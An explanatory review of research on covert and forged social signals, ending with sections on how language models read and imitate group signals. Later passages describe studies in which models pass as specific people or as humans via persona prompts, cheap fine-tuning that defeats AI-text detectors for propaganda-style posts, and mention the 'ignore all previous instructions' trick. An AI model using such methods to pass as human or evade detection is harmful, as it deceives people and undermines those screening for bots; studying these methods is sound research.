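People also keep signals secret to avoid making enemies. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) presents the first formal model of the choice between open and covert signals. Everyone who notices an open signal learns whether they resemble the sender. Only people who resemble the sender recognize a covert signal, and it reaches fewer of them than an open signal would. Everyone else behaves as if there had been no signal.

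People come to like the sender if they learn that they are similar, and to dislike the sender if they learn that they differ. Smaldino and colleagues call people who notice nothing "generous" if they stay neutral towards a stranger by default, and "churlish" if they dislike anyone who has not shown similarity.

For example, suppose a new employee joins an office of 100 people, ten of whom share her values. If she stated her views openly, she would reach 80 people in the office, while a covert joke would reach four of the ten who share her values.

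| What she does | Default of the office | Like her | Neutral | Dislike her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States her views | Generous | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Makes a covert joke | Generous | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| States her views | Churlish | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| Makes a covert joke | Churlish | 4 | 0 | 96 |

In a generous office, she makes half as many friends with the joke as she would by speaking up, but 72 fewer enemies. In a churlish office, she may as well speak up, because she would also make enemies by staying silent.

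Whether enemies matter depends on how people come to work together. In the model, people sometimes choose their partners, and those who like each other are more likely to pair up. Two similar partners then earn 1 each, while two dissimilar partners earn nothing. At other times people have to work with whoever is there, like two students assigned to a joint project. Each then earns 1 however different they are, but earns less if their partner dislikes them, and less still if the dislike is mutual.

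Free choice always favours open signals and churlish receivers, because both help people find partners like themselves. Forced pairing favours generous receivers, since disliking a partner you cannot avoid only makes the work harder. It also favours covert signals as long as the share of churlish people stays below

(1 − s) / (1 − s × r/R)

where s is the chance that two people are similar, R is the chance of noticing an open signal, and r is the chance that a similar person notices a covert one. In the office, s is 0.1 and r/R is 0.5, so the joke is the better choice unless about 95% of the staff are churlish. If half the staff shared her values, the threshold would drop to 67%.

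When meetings between similar people and between dissimilar people both matter, the kind of signal that spreads can depend on how easily people avoid those they dislike. Smaldino and colleagues give a case in which both kinds of meeting count equally and one pair in ten is similar. Covert signals take over the population if disliking someone lowers the odds of pairing up by 10%, but open signals take over if it lowers them by 40%. Covert signals should therefore be common in places like offices and schools, where people cannot easily avoid each other. Smaldino and Turner (2020) add in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations* that members of "invisible" minorities should use covert signals more, because they are less likely to meet similar people by chance. For example, gay men in mid-twentieth-century America could ask whether a new acquaintance was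 "a friend of Dorothy".

Encrypted humour, which only people with the right background understand, may be the most common kind of covert signal. Suppose a headteacher unveils the school's fourth vision statement in five years, and a new teacher says, "I'll clear some wall space." The headteacher hears an offer of help, while colleagues who think such statements are a waste of time recognise an ally. Smaldino and colleagues compare this kind of joke to a digital signature, which proves that the sender holds a secret key without revealing the key. An outsider could memorise and repeat this joke, but would struggle to make a new one for a different situation.

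The model mainly explains why people who have nothing to gain by deceiving each other would still signal covertly. It does not explain why covert signals are honest, because it assumes that the group has already dealt with free riders and that nobody in it can send a false signal. It also assumes that outsiders never notice a covert signal, though Smaldino and colleagues report that the main results hold when outsiders sometimes do.

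Tamara van der Does, Smaldino and others tested the theory in 2022 with political tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election. They classed a tweet as covert if its political leaning was clearer to the writer's own side than to the other side. In an experiment, participants changed their use of covert and open tweets according to their audience's politics, as the theory predicts. People seem to adapt their signals to their audience, at least when the stakes are low.

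### Catching fake accents

An accent is a signal that outsiders probably cannot copy easily, and researchers can test this by asking people to try. People do adjust their accents a little to show whose side they are on, but exaggerating your own accent is much easier than acquiring someone else's. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, the linguist William Labov found that the strength of islanders' accents varied with how they saw themselves in relation to outsiders. In a 1977 experiment, Welsh speakers broadened their accents when a hostile English interviewer questioned them.

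*Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman, Crema and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could spot imitations of seven accents from the UK and Ireland. Volunteers read sentences in their natural voices, then imitated recordings of people with other accents. The team chose the six imitations of each accent that it found most convincing. Fifty-five people then listened to recordings of their own accent, half of them fake, and got 69% of their answers right. In a larger online round, 934 people got 62% right. Those with one of the seven accents heard only recordings of that accent, while the others heard one real and one fake recording of each accent.

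A follow-up, *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman and Foley, 2025), repeated the test through newspaper websites with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Speakers of the seven accents were right 64% to 71% of the time, and everyone else 50% to 57%. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers. Received pronunciation is the standard accent of British English.

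| Accent | Other listeners, 2024 | Native listeners, 2024 | Native listeners, 2025 | Number of native listeners, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 59–76% | 68–83% | 62–75% | 28 |
| Bristol | 48–70% | 50–75% | 52–78% | 4 |
| Dublin | 46–68% | 62–80% | 71–80% | 42 |
| Essex | 52–73% | 50–70% | 46–69% | 8 |
| Glasgow | 48–71% | 66–85% | 71–81% | 34 |
| North-east England | 52–73% | 66–84% | 40–66% | 5 |
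| Received pronunciation | 42–64% | 51–67% | 50–60% | 60 |

Natives of Dublin and Glasgow did clearly better than other listeners in both studies. So did natives of north-east England in 2024, but only five took part in the follow-up. Goodman and Foley also report that Belfast natives did better in 2024, although the interval for that difference included zero. The evidence for Belfast is stronger in the 2025 data.

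Goodman and colleagues suggest that conflict between groups explains the regional pattern. Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow have had centuries of tension, particularly with the south-east of England, so people there had more reason to notice impostors. Many speakers of the Essex accent moved to Essex from London only in recent decades. They also cite Timur Kuran's account of how hats became ethnic markers in India. Towards the end of British rule, people began to call the cheap homespun hats that Hindus wore "Gandhi caps", Muslims adopted fur hats, and anyone who wore the other group's hat risked their reputation.

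Another possible explanation is that some accents are harder to imitate. Goodman and Foley reject this because speakers of received pronunciation did no better than the American participants. But those speakers heard only received pronunciation, so their scores don't show how hard a Glasgow accent is to fake. The 2024 comparison is more useful because outsiders also judged Glasgow recordings, and did no better on them than on most other accents. Even so, imitators may make mistakes in Glaswegian that only Glaswegians hear. Familiarity may also explain the difference, since received pronunciation is common in British broadcasting, so imitators have had plenty of practice and its native speakers have no special knowledge. An attempt to predict accuracy from a region's ethnic diversity was inconclusive.

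The experiments also differ from real life in ways that could make faking look easier or harder than it is. The recordings lasted about two seconds, and a real impostor would have to keep going for much longer. Goodman and colleagues cite forthcoming work on tests for asylum seekers, which use more speech. In that work, Syrian listeners correctly judged whether speakers were authentic in about 90% to 100% of cases. But the imitators in the experiments were volunteers with no training and little to gain.

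Fake accents are also rarer in real life. Suppose a Dubliner correctly judges 75% of real Dublin accents and 75% of fake ones, and one in twenty of the Dublin accents she hears is fake. When she thinks an accent is fake, she will be right only about 14% of the time. A sensible Dubliner would therefore say nothing and listen longer, which gives an impostor more time to do harm.

Even imperfect detection can deter mimics. In 2023 Goodman and his colleagues published simulations in which members of one group tried to pass as members of another over many generations. The simulations were named after the biblical story of Shibboleth, in which a tribe at war identified its enemies by how they pronounced that word, then killed them. How well insiders could detect mimicry predicted the outcome better than how heavily they punished the mimics they caught.

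Raising the risk of getting caught can deter a mimic more than raising the punishment. Suppose a mimic gains 10 by passing, loses 20 if caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught. His expected gain is 8 − 4 = 4. Doubling the punishment reduces this to 0, but doubling the risk reduces it to −2, because a mimic who is caught also misses the gain from passing. The main punishment is often loss of reputation, which only works if other people hear about the cheating, so a cheat who can move to another town and start again has much less to fear.

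Nobody knows how many mimics get through. Fearon gives the example of fake identity cards. We might know how many teenagers there are and how many get caught trying to buy alcohol with a fake card, but not how many have one. If a bar catches ten in a month, it might check everybody and spot nine fakes in ten, in which case about eleven people tried. Or it might check one customer in five and spot half of the fakes, in which case a hundred people tried. Value signals raise the same problem, because people remember only the forgers who failed.

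### Signals that fail when they look deliberate

A forger also has to hide the effort. Many people would trust a colleague less if he announced over lunch that he was a deeply honest person. Suppose 10% of people who share your values say so outright to a stranger, compared with 30% of those who don't share them but want something from you. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so if you started out 50% confident that the speaker shares your values, the announcement should lower that to 25%. The same information might have raised your confidence if you had picked it up from a story about something else.

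The psychologist David Pinsof calls this kind of behaviour a social paradox. For instance, people gain status by seeming not to care about it. In *The Evolution of Social Paradoxes*, he traces such behaviour to our habit of asking why others act as they do. Once people recognise an attempt to impress them, it stops working, so those making the attempt have to disguise it, often from themselves as well. The politician who broadens his regional accent at rallies gains from it only while the audience thinks he always talks that way.

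Some signals work even when everyone knows they are deliberate. Wedding guests know that the couple chose to make their vows in public, but the vows are still convincing because breaking them would have serious consequences. A blush, by contrast, is informative because people can't blush on purpose. Most of the signals that make two strangers "click" are closer to the blush. This makes them harder to fake, because a forger who uses a joke, for example, has to get it right and also seem not to have prepared it. But it also helps forgers who succeed, because readers lower their guard when they see no sign of effort.

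### Affinity fraud

People do forge these signals for money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses the term affinity fraud for investment scams aimed at members of a particular group, such as a church or an ethnic community. The fraudsters often belong to the group, or pretend to. Many first win over a respected leader, who then recommends the investment in good faith. Members have sound reasons to trust the leader, so the fraudster gains their trust without having to earn it.

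Bernard Madoff ran the largest known fraud of this kind. For decades he took money from investors, many of them Jewish families and charities in New York and Florida, and paid earlier clients with later clients' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. They had lost close to $20 billion of their own deposits. The foundation of Elie Wiesel, the Holocaust survivor and writer, lost $15.2 million, nearly everything it had. In 2009 a judge sentenced Madoff to 150 years in prison.

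Most of the protections against forgery were useless here, because most of Madoff's signals were real. He was Jewish, had grown up in Queens, gave to the same causes as his clients and served as treasurer of the board of Yeshiva University. An insider who checked would have found that he belonged. He faked the concern for his clients that fellow members assumed came with belonging. The cost of the signals did not deter him either, since a few large donations are cheap next to billions of dollars. He also avoided looking as if he was deliberately courting investors. He seldom asked anyone to invest and turned some people away, so many clients felt lucky that he had let them in.

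Madoff's reputation held because he paid on time, until clients who needed cash in the financial crisis asked for more than he had. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst from Boston, had been warning the Securities and Exchange Commission about him since 2000. Markopolos had worked out that the returns were impossible, without any particular sense of what Madoff was like as a person.

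## Can AI read the signals?

A language model usually has only people's writing to go on, so it misses cues such as pauses and crossed arms. But it was trained on writing from far more groups than any person could join. Its success depends partly on the task. It may have to infer someone's values or traits from ordinary talk, decode a signal meant for insiders, judge whether a speaker is sincere, or put into words a difference that people only sense. A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at another, just as people are better at predicting a partner's generosity than at catching a lie.

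### Inferring values and traits from conversation

Models can infer many personal facts from harmless-looking text. Robin Staab and colleagues found that models do this almost as accurately as human readers, at a fraction of the cost. Values are harder to study, because nobody can look up the right answer.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared an AI's reading of people's values with their own answers. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about chores, video games, rodeos and worries at work. They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has 57 questions about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and humility. Each question describes a person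 who cares about something, and respondents rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. A language model then read each participant's chats and answered the same questions on their behalf.

The model's scores for the 19 values correlated with participants' own scores at about 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. Its scores matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because a random whole number from 1 to 6 falls within one point of any answer from 2 to 5 half of the time.

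Some of the correlation may also come from values that most young people rank alike. Without seeing the chats, a model could predict that a 23-year-old student cares more about her friends than about dominating people. To read individuals, it has to identify who cares more than others about a particular value. Yun and colleagues measured how well the model did this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its scores were highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). The model tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

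One of the model's typical errors was to treat silence as indifference. It gave a participant who never talked about national security a 2 for caring about it, although he had given himself a 5. Suppose that 20% of people who care about national security would bring it up in a month of small talk, compared with 5% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 80/95, or 0.84, so someone who was 50% confident that he cared should still be 46% confident after hearing nothing. The model also missed connections. It gave a man who often talked about meditation a 2 for caring about nature, when he had given himself a 6 and thought the link was obvious. But it sometimes inferred values well from indirect evidence. It correctly gave another participant a 5 for national security by connecting his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

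The model also explained its answers, and the explanations could be more convincing than was justified. When the participant with the low score for national security read that he did not really think about the subject, he began to doubt his own answer. Participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that the model has read them correctly. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. One of those five realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, so people's own answers are an imperfect standard too. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived accuracy from real accuracy, and warn that a system could use its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

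A model may agree with people because it shares their prejudices. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) asked 748 people to discuss a survival problem in groups of four and elect a leader, whose score on the problem decided the group's reward. Everyone also solved it alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader. Men made up half of each group and did no better than the others. When participants could see each other's names and genders, they elected a man 64% of the time, and the gap between the elected leader and the best candidate was 15%.

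Language models then read the transcripts and played the part of each group member. In one test, the models were also given the members' genders and other personal details. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same leaders as the human groups much more often than chance and reproduced their mistakes. Claude Haiku 3.5 agreed with people less but chose better leaders, with a gap of only 2%. In another test, the models had the transcripts without the personal details, and their choices no longer matched people's at all. This suggests the earlier match came mainly from those details, not from cues in the conversation. These were small models from early 2025, and larger ones may get more information from a transcript.

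### Decoding covert signals

Groups that want to exclude outsiders often develop words that outsiders do not understand. de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), tested models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. From 19.4 million posts, they used statistics to pick 3,050 candidate words for each forum. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then accepted a word as in-group language if seeing someone use it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that the person belonged to the group. In other words, they judged whether the word's likelihood ratio was above 1. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

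The researchers then tested seven models, none newer than 2024, on the same decisions. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that the experts had accepted) and recall (the share of accepted words that the model flagged). The best scores, both from Llama 3.3, were 80% for Incels and 64% for Stormfront. In-group words were much rarer in the Stormfront list, so a program that flagged every word would score only 23% there, compared with 63% on Incels. Llama 3.3 therefore improved on this crude strategy much more for Stormfront, even though its score there was lower.

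How well Llama 3.3 understood the words depended heavily on context. When it defined Incels terms without any examples, experts judged 45% of its definitions correct. With full instructions and ten posts containing the word, they judged 90% correct. A moderator or an infiltrator can easily find ten posts on a public forum, but someone who overhears a remark at a party doesn't have other examples to compare it with.

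The errors that de Kock and colleagues describe involve terms that depend, like encrypted jokes, on an event or convention that insiders know about. Llama took "roping", which means suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships. It interpreted "going ER" as extreme distress or rage, when the phrase refers to committing a mass murder like Elliot Rodger's. It also invented the phrase "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" to explain KLASP, a Ku Klux Klan acronym for "Klannish loyalty, a sacred principle". But Llama correctly translated advice to "gymcel to looksmaxx" as advice to improve one's appearance through exercise. Incels build many of their words from a few parts such as "cel" and "maxx", so a reader who knows the parts can work out new combinations.

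Models may do worse on extremist language than on other jargon because developers usually filter toxic text out of the training data. If so, these results may underestimate how well a model would understand birdwatchers' jargon. Further training can narrow the gap. When de Kock and colleagues trained a smaller language model on posts from the forums, it became better at classifying radical content, even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology.

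Dog whistles, ordinary words with a second meaning for insiders, pose an extra problem because most people who use the words don't intend the second meaning. In 2023, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues tested a model on a glossary of 300 dog whistles and found that it explained the covert meanings better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle". They used only five examples to test whether the model could tell if a particular speaker meant a phrase as a dog whistle, which is harder than knowing that the phrase can be one. Covert uses are probably so rare that, as with fake accents, most flagged uses would be innocent even if the rate of false alarms were low.

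Models differ in which errors they make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested how well several models detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. The phrase in the title works because "not good", said quickly in Mandarin, sounds like the word for newspaper. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen 2.5 model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. The best choice depends on the job, because a researcher collecting new slang can discard false alarms, while a platform that bans people for coded insults needs to keep them rare.

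A model that relies only on its training data can't recognise references newer than that data. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues laughed when Day failed to recognise *KPop Demon Hunters*, a film that had just come out. Searching the web would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with a phrase a group invented last week in a private chat.

### Judging whether a speaker is sincere

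Reading people is harder when they are trying to mislead. In a hypothetical guessing game, each player has to work out the true answer to a yes-or-no question about a partner. Both answers are equally likely, and half of the partners always lie. A player who cannot tell who is lying learns nothing from a partner's answer. A player who can tell lies from truth 54% of the time, the average for people in lie detection experiments, could reverse the answers that seemed false and be right equally often. To do better, the player would need other evidence, such as a slip about where the partner grew up.

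Players would also do badly if they believed too much. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Markowitz and Hancock titled *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*. Truth bias is the tendency to assume that people are telling the truth. It works well at a dinner party, where most statements are true, but a player who believed everyone in the guessing game would be wrong about half of the facts.

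Another way to judge sincerity is to ask what the speaker stands to gain. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that test whether models consider this.

In the first experiment, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour than the other. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers. After guessing, this player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer, supposedly obtained by spying, and could then revise the guess. The same model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both parts. Like people, who discount signals that look deliberate, the models gave more weight to the spied answers than to the advice. They also moved their guesses further towards the other player's when the two were cooperating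 than when they were competing.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made them more credulous. People in the original version of the game moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. With written reasoning, the models moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four cases.

The second experiment compared the models with a formal account of how much a recommendation should count. It assumes that a speaker cares about a weighted sum:

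joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. Suppose a good investment would earn you $500, a bad one would lose you $500, and the speaker gets a $100 commission if you buy.

| Speaker | Commission | Joint reward if the investment is good | Joint reward if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
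| Friend (λ = 0.5) | $100 | 300 | −200 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.1) | $100 | 140 | 40 |
| Friend (λ = 0.5) | $1,000 | 750 | 250 |

With the small commission, the friend would want you to buy only a good investment, so their recommendation is strong evidence. The stranger would want you to buy even a bad one, so their recommendation is weak evidence. With the large commission, even the friend benefits when you buy a bad investment. In the full account, a larger reward makes a recommendation more likely but not certain, so the evidence weakens gradually as the commission grows. A vigilant listener infers from the recommendation how good the investment probably is.

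Wu and colleagues had models judge recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four levels of payment. When models answered directly, their judgements correlated with people's at more than 0.9 and with the formal account at more than 0.78. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.87 with people's judgements and 0.32 to 0.72 with the formal account.

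The third experiment used 300 sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, for products such as NordVPN and AG1 nutrition. Models read the transcripts and rated the speaker's intentions and incentives and the quality of the product. The correlation between the models' judgements and the formal account was below 0.2, so the account explained less than 4% of the variation in those judgements. This was partly because other material in the transcripts distracted the models from the speaker's motives. Instructing the models to focus on intentions and incentives improved the results substantially. The correlation may also have been low because every speaker was paid, which left less variation in motives to detect.

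These results suggest that the models could use information about motives when someone pointed it out, but often failed to when it was buried in a story. Someone forging value signals would probably tell a long story, so a person using a model to check a charming financial adviser would do well to ask it directly how the adviser gets paid.

### Naming differences that people only sense

People who use several chatbots can often tell which one wrote an answer, but may struggle to say how. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system that tries to turn such impressions into dimensions that researchers can test. They call these dimensions "vibes". A vibe might run from formal to friendly, with a short definition of each end. The system works as follows:

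1. It starts with pairs of answers that two models gave to the same prompts, along with a record of which answers people preferred. GPT-4o reads a few pairs at a time and proposes ways in which the two models differ. The system then keeps the proposals that come up most often.
2. Two other language models judge a new set of pairs on each vibe. They score a pair 1 if the first model's answer is higher on that vibe, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as 0 if the order changes it.
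3. The system discards vibes on which the judges rarely agree, and vibes that do not separate the two models. For example, if the first model is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs, less friendly in 20 and equally friendly in 20, the average score for friendliness is 0.4. A vibe needs an average of at least 0.05 to survive.
4. A simple statistical model gives each remaining vibe a weight and uses them all to predict which model wrote which answer. A similar model predicts which answer people preferred.
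5. A language model examines the pairs that the system matched to the wrong models and looks for vibes that are not yet on the list. The process then repeats, though it finds little of use after three to five rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues tried this on real conversations in which users compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier and more willing to say controversial things, while the other two commented more on ethics and their own limitations. The vibes predicted which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and which answer users preferred 61% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

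The paper also compares VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier study, 200 people had compared answers by human experts with answers by GPT-3.5 and summarised the differences. VibeCheck found most of the same ones, such as that the experts were more casual and cited more sources. It missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, and that it took questions literally, while the experts wandered off the question and could pick up on hidden meanings. A reader has to know the facts to notice the first difference, and has to guess what the person asking wanted to know to notice the second.

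The 80% accuracy suggests that people can put much of what they sense into words once it has been pointed out. This fits Polanyi's view that people can often observe a hidden cue after an experimenter has identified it. But VibeCheck favours cues that are easy to name. Its instructions are to find differences that humans can easily interpret, and it discards any that its judges cannot agree on.

VibeCheck would also miss cues that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of swearing and quoting scripture, only the combination set apart the people who share your values. If VibeCheck compared those people with everyone else, each habit would average about 0 and be discarded. It could also miss a habit that depends on the situation. If one group jokes more than the other at funerals and less at weddings, the difference might average out to nothing.

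The accuracy of 61% for preferences is harder to interpret. People may prefer an answer because it is correct, and two people often disagree about the same pair of answers, so tacit cues don't account for everything VibeCheck fails to predict.

Naming a cue is also different from explaining it. "Funnier" is a clear label, but nobody could learn from it how to be funny, let alone which joke will make a particular congregation laugh. VibeCheck can use the label because its judges are language models that already recognise humour, so much of the tacit knowledge stays inside those models. They can use the label to test whether a difference exists, but it isn't enough to teach an outsider to pass.

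One could measure what the named vibes leave out by training another system to identify the author from the full text, without naming anything. If it were right 95% of the time, compared with 80% using the named vibes, the texts would contain a good deal of information that the list had missed.

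## Can AI produce the signals?

A model that recognises a group's jokes and jargon may still be unable to write like a member, just as many people can recognise a Glasgow accent but few outsiders can put one on. Someone who wants a model to imitate a group can describe the group in the instructions, show the model examples of the group's writing, or train it further on that writing (fine-tuning).

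### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

The easiest way to get a model to produce a group's signals is to describe the group in the instructions. A user might ask for a message from a retired Welsh farmer who distrusts vets, and the model would draw on what it learned about such people in training. But nobody can list all the cues that mark a group, so the model has to fill in most of them, and it may use the features that outsiders associate with the group.

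Examples can contain cues that the user has never noticed, such as how long messages usually are or whether people say hello. A few examples cover only a few situations, so developers often add retrieval, in which software searches old messages for ones relevant to the current conversation and passes them to the model.

Fine-tuning can draw on thousands of messages and makes the group's habits the model's default, but it can teach those habits without the reasons for them. If a farmer often changes the subject because a cow has escaped, a model fine-tuned on his messages may change the subject for no reason.

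*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods by having models imitate particular people. In three-minute text conversations, 114 participants talked with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it was. All the models in the table could also retrieve memories drawn from the person's old messages.

| Who was replying | Judged to be the real person |
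|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown examples | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the largest set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and fine-tuning it cost less than $5. The models that had only examples to copy were recognizable because they were too polished and enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones tended to jump between topics. Participants knew they might be talking to an AI and were suspicious enough to reject the real person 29% of the time.

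Fine-tuning also seems to capture a person's tone, while retrieval supplies their opinions. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Asked about films, a fine-tuned model gave a short answer in the volunteer's manner. A model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like anyone in particular. When people who knew the volunteer ranked the answers, a model with both methods beat one with fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons. Someone forging value signals would probably need both, since an insider might notice the wrong tone or the wrong opinion.

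### Posts on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested imitation on a larger scale in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. Nine openly available models, most of them small, wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply had to match the style of a particular user or, on Bluesky, of a cluster of similar users. The team then trained a separate program, a classifier, to tell the models' replies from human ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

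When the models had just a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The description hardly helped. Ten examples of the user's replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and retrieved posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning the models as well then made some harder to detect and others easier. When each model wrote 20 replies and software picked the one that looked most human, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

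Emotional tone was the most persistent sign that a reply was AI-generated. Once the models had examples and retrieved posts, they matched people's use of hashtags and emojis much better. But a score for rude or abusive language (toxicity) still distinguished their replies from human ones, and it became more important relative to other clues on X and Reddit. Words for positive emotion still differed on Bluesky and X, and words for negative emotion on Reddit. The most useful single feature, however, became average word length.

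This may be partly because developers train assistants to be civil, which makes it harder for them to imitate users in a forum where everyone sneers at politicians. The models without that training were harder to detect, but the classifier could still detect them. Emotion also depends on context that the models lacked. A user may be furious at a mild remark because of something the other person wrote last week.

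Pagan and colleagues also found a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of the user's real reply. They scored each AI reply on how close it came to that meaning, with 1 for identical and about 0 for unrelated. On Bluesky, the median score was 0.51 when they picked the closest of the 20 replies and 0.32 when they picked the most human-looking one. The gaps on X and Reddit were similar. The two methods chose the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

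This does not mean that a model must garble a message to make it sound human. The models were given the post but not what the user wanted to say in response, so they had to guess an opinion as well as imitate a style. Even two friends who talk alike might reply quite differently to the same news. A propagandist, however, knows the message and only needs the model to phrase it.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested that situation in *When Detection Fails*. They collected 11,000 human posts from X on 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion, and had GPT-4o summarise the topic and stance of each. Models then wrote new posts from the summaries. Some of the models had been fine-tuned on up to 2,000 posts about random subjects. The fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26.

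Fine-tuning made GPT-4o's posts much harder to recognise:

| Who or what was judging | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61% | 54% |

The two studies got similar detection results but describe them differently. Pagan and colleagues, whose results ranged from 70% to 80%, conclude that AI posts remain clearly distinguishable. Dawkins and colleagues got between 72% and 86% for their fine-tuned models with a detector trained on the same model it had to catch. They still call the posts virtually undetectable in practice, because a real defender would not have that model. A detector trained on posts from ordinary GPT-4o almost always caught ordinary GPT-4o, but did no better than chance against the fine-tuned version. The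 fine-tuned models' posts therefore still differ from human ones, but a defender may have no way to learn what the differences are.

The studies also compared fine-tuning with different baselines. Dawkins and colleagues compared it with a bare instruction to write in a casual style, which left a lot for fine-tuning to add. In the other study, the models already had examples and retrieved posts that showed the style.

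Both studies judged one short post at a time, which favours the forger. If a detector classified 72% of posts correctly and its errors were independent, taking its majority verdict on eleven posts from one account would classify the account correctly 94% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a detector fooled by one post is likely to be fooled by similar ones, but each further post still gives readers more evidence about an impostor.

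Neither study tested whether AI could pass as a member of a group. The detectors and readers had to tell machines from people, so a person who voted against Brexit but pretended to support it would have passed as human. Fine-tuning on random posts taught the models how people write on X, which is only part of what Brexit supporters would notice.

### A persona that passes for human

Style also matters in live conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were students at the University of California, San Diego, and workers from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants.

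Some of the models received only basic information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and video games. These models had to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, keep most answers under five words, and use slang such as "ngl" (not gonna lie), but not constantly. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had worked best in an earlier trial of five prompts.

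The table shows how often judges picked the machine over the real person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. The model was the same in both cases, so it could already write like this teenager, and a page of instructions was enough to make it do so. The persona also made the task easier, because a shy person who types four words at a time reveals little, and people don't expect a 19-year-old gamer to know much about tax law.

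Students were harder to fool than Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that they could use common ground, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. If so, shared knowledge could help groups keep impostors out. But the students also did better against ELIZA, which a judge can catch without knowing anything about the campus, so perhaps they were paying more attention. Either way, they still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student more than two thirds of the time.

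### The rules people use to spot AI

Judges often relied on rules that did not work. In the study by Jones and Bergen, judges most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo, and on the flow of the conversation. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how directly the other party answered questions, or on the other party not knowing something an AI would know. About 61% of games included small talk about the other party's day or personal details, but questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or used a trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so.

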